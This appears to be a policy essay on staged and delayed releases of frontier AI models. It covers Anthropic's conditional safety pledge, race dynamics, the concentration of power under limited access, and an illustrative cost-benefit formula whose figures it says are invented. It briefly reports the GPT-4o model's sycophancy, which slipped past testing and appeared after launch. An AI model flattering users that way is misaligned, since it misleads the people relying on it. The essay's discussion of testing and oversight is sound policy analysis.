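Anthropic once promised in its safety policy not to develop or release a model above certain levels of capability until it had adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 it made the promise conditional, saying it would hold back "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" (quoted from Axios in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*). The company cited competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation, according to TBPN Digest (2026).

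RogerDearnaley gives a simple version of the reasoning. Suppose powerful AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if the careful company builds it quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. If the careful company stops, the chance is 60%. If it continues and has one chance in three of getting there first, the chance is:

⅓ × 80% + ⅔ × 60% ≈ 67%

The calculation that makes stopping alone look worse than continuing assumes that the company's presence has no effect on how fast its rivals move. If rivals hurry because of its models, and this lowers both figures by more than seven percentage points, the company would do better to stop. Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field", although he thinks Anthropic's influence on other companies' safety practices makes up for it. The disagreement about unilateral pauses is largely about which of these effects is bigger, and nobody has measured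 either.

The new wording also has a practical weakness, because it protects people least when the race is closest, which is when every developer has the strongest reason to cut its tests short. And Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is "significant".

The company still chose to delay pretraining nine months later, when it described its lead as a few months at most. A developer can evidently wait without having made an unconditional promise to do so, but outsiders then have less reason to expect it to wait next time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that "ad hoc decisions to slow down" are not enough and that the leading companies need predictable, verifiable pacing. A common rule would also set each of them back less, because a wait that applies to everyone leaves their relative positions almost unchanged.

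### Power and publicity

While access is limited, a few organisations have abilities that everyone else lacks. Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, considers this a structural shift, according to a summary of his critique in bayesiansapien's *Anthropic's Mythos Model* (2026). In April 2026 Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, after months of conflict with the Pentagon. The government wanted Mythos Preview for its hacking ability, which was also why the model was kept from the public.

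Giving the model to everyone would have spread that power more evenly, but criminals would also have had it before anyone had repaired the flaws. The objection is strongest when the developer keeps using the model during a hold that lasts months. A wait that also applies to the developer's own staff, like the 24-hour hold on Mythos Preview, gives nobody an advantage. Publishing the admission criteria and setting a deadline for reviewing each restriction would reduce the problem further, but cannot remove it in a limited release.

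Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, makes a related charge against compulsory waits. In comments reproduced by Freedom Bunker, he said that rules for companies with many lawyers let those companies write the rules and shut others out. Amodei's proposed law would exempt developers far behind the frontier, which partly answers his objection. But a small company that catches up would face the same tests and waits as Anthropic, which has just raised $81 billion. A government that wants new competitors could pay for their tests.

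People have suspected since GPT-2 that caution is a form of advertising, because calling a model too dangerous to sell makes it sound very good. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's warnings keep appearing close to product launches or share sales, though it admits it cannot prove anyone timed them. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because if a company has a dozen launches and financing events a year, scattered at random, an essay published on any given day has about an even chance of falling within 11 days of one.

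Insiders' motives are hard to judge from outside. In 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), Albergotti wrote that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026), he treated the call for a slowdown as mainly commercial. Both judgments may be right, since people can sincerely believe something that also helps their business.

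It is more useful to ask whether the claim of danger is true. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic could not have bluffed about Mythos Preview for long, because it gave the model to the world's largest technology and security companies, which would soon have noticed. This is a convincing argument that the ability existed, but a less convincing one about how far ahead of competitors the model was. The delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also hard to explain as publicity, since the public did not hear about it until three months later.

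### Is staging worth the trouble?

If a developer's tests find every dangerous ability, and its software catches every attempt at misuse, the developer has nothing left to learn from a limited release. Many new models are also only slightly better than models already on sale, so they add little new danger that a gradual release could limit.

How much harm a limited release prevents depends on how many faults tests and monitoring miss. Suppose tests catch 90% of serious faults and monitoring stops 90% of the rest. One fault in 100 then gets through, and a limited release that catches half of what remains prevents harm from 0.5 faults in every 100. If tests and monitoring each catch only 50%, 25 faults in 100 get through and the same limited release prevents harm from 12.5, or 25 times as many.

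Events in 2026 suggest that the leading companies' testing and misuse safeguards are not yet strong enough to justify shorter waits. OpenAI's staff saw failures in its long-running model that earlier tests had not covered, and Anthropic judged its misuse classifiers too weak for its next models. A developer with a strong record in testing and misuse detection could reasonably shorten its stages, particularly for a small update.

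Other critics think that developers should release systems to the public sooner, because they learn more from real use than from laboratory tests. The best evidence is the sycophantic GPT-4o, which passed OpenAI's tests but whose sycophancy became clear within three days of launch. People outside the company also learn from public use. According to TIME, ChatGPT made regulators take seriously the kind of risk that Amodei had worried about for years. Anthropic's private tests of Claude in 2022 could not have had that effect.

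Staged release keeps much of the advantage of early public use, since 50,000 users will find most of the faults that five million would, and fewer people suffer from them. It does delay what society learns, because legislators and teachers learn little from a product they have never seen. Early contact is probably worth it for faults that annoy or mislead people. But if a system could help people make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks, society would learn about that danger from the first disaster.

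### Comparing harm avoided with benefit delayed

A developer can put both sides of the decision into one comparison. A wait is worthwhile if the harm it should prevent is greater than the benefit it postpones:

p × q × (1 − s) × H > w × (B + L)

Here p is the chance that the model would cause a serious harm if released now, and H is the size of that harm. q is the chance that waiting prevents the harm, through a repair or other people's preparations, and s is the chance that a rival's model causes the same harm anyway. The losses from waiting depend on w, the length of the wait in weeks, B, the weekly benefit that users lose, and L, the developer's weekly loss.

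All the numbers below are invented, and B is the same $15 million as in the earlier example. In the basic case, p is 2%, q is 50%, s is 20%, H is $10 billion, w is two weeks and L is $5 million.

| Change to the basic case | Harm avoided | Benefit delayed | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $80 million | $40 million | Wait |
| Users lose twice as much each week | $80 million | $70 million | Wait |
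| A rival is 80% likely to cause the harm anyway | $20 million | $40 million | Release |
| The wait has only a 10% chance of preventing the harm | $16 million | $40 million | Release |
| The harm would cost $1 billion | $8 million | $40 million | Release |
| The harm would cost $100 billion | $800 million | $40 million | Wait |

Whether a hold is worthwhile usually depends on the expected harm, p × H, and most disputes about holds are about this number because it is so uncertain. A developer can estimate the weekly benefit from sales and use, perhaps to within a factor of three. Two careful people's estimates of the same model's expected harm could differ by a factor of a thousand, which is too large a gap for any likely error in the sales forecast to offset.

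The developer's costs and benefits can also differ from society's. In the basic case, waiting costs the developer $10 million. If lawsuits and damage to its reputation would make it pay a tenth of the harm, waiting saves it only $8 million, so it would release the model even though society as a whole would gain $40 million from the wait. Higher liability or a compulsory hold could correct this.

The wait is worth extending only if each extra week raises q, the chance of preventing the harm, by enough to justify that week's cost. In the basic case, a week costs $20 million, so it must raise q by at least 12.5 percentage points. If the harm would cost $100 billion, 1.25 points are enough. If nobody tests the model, repairs anything or prepares for its release during the wait, q is zero, and even one day costs more than it saves.
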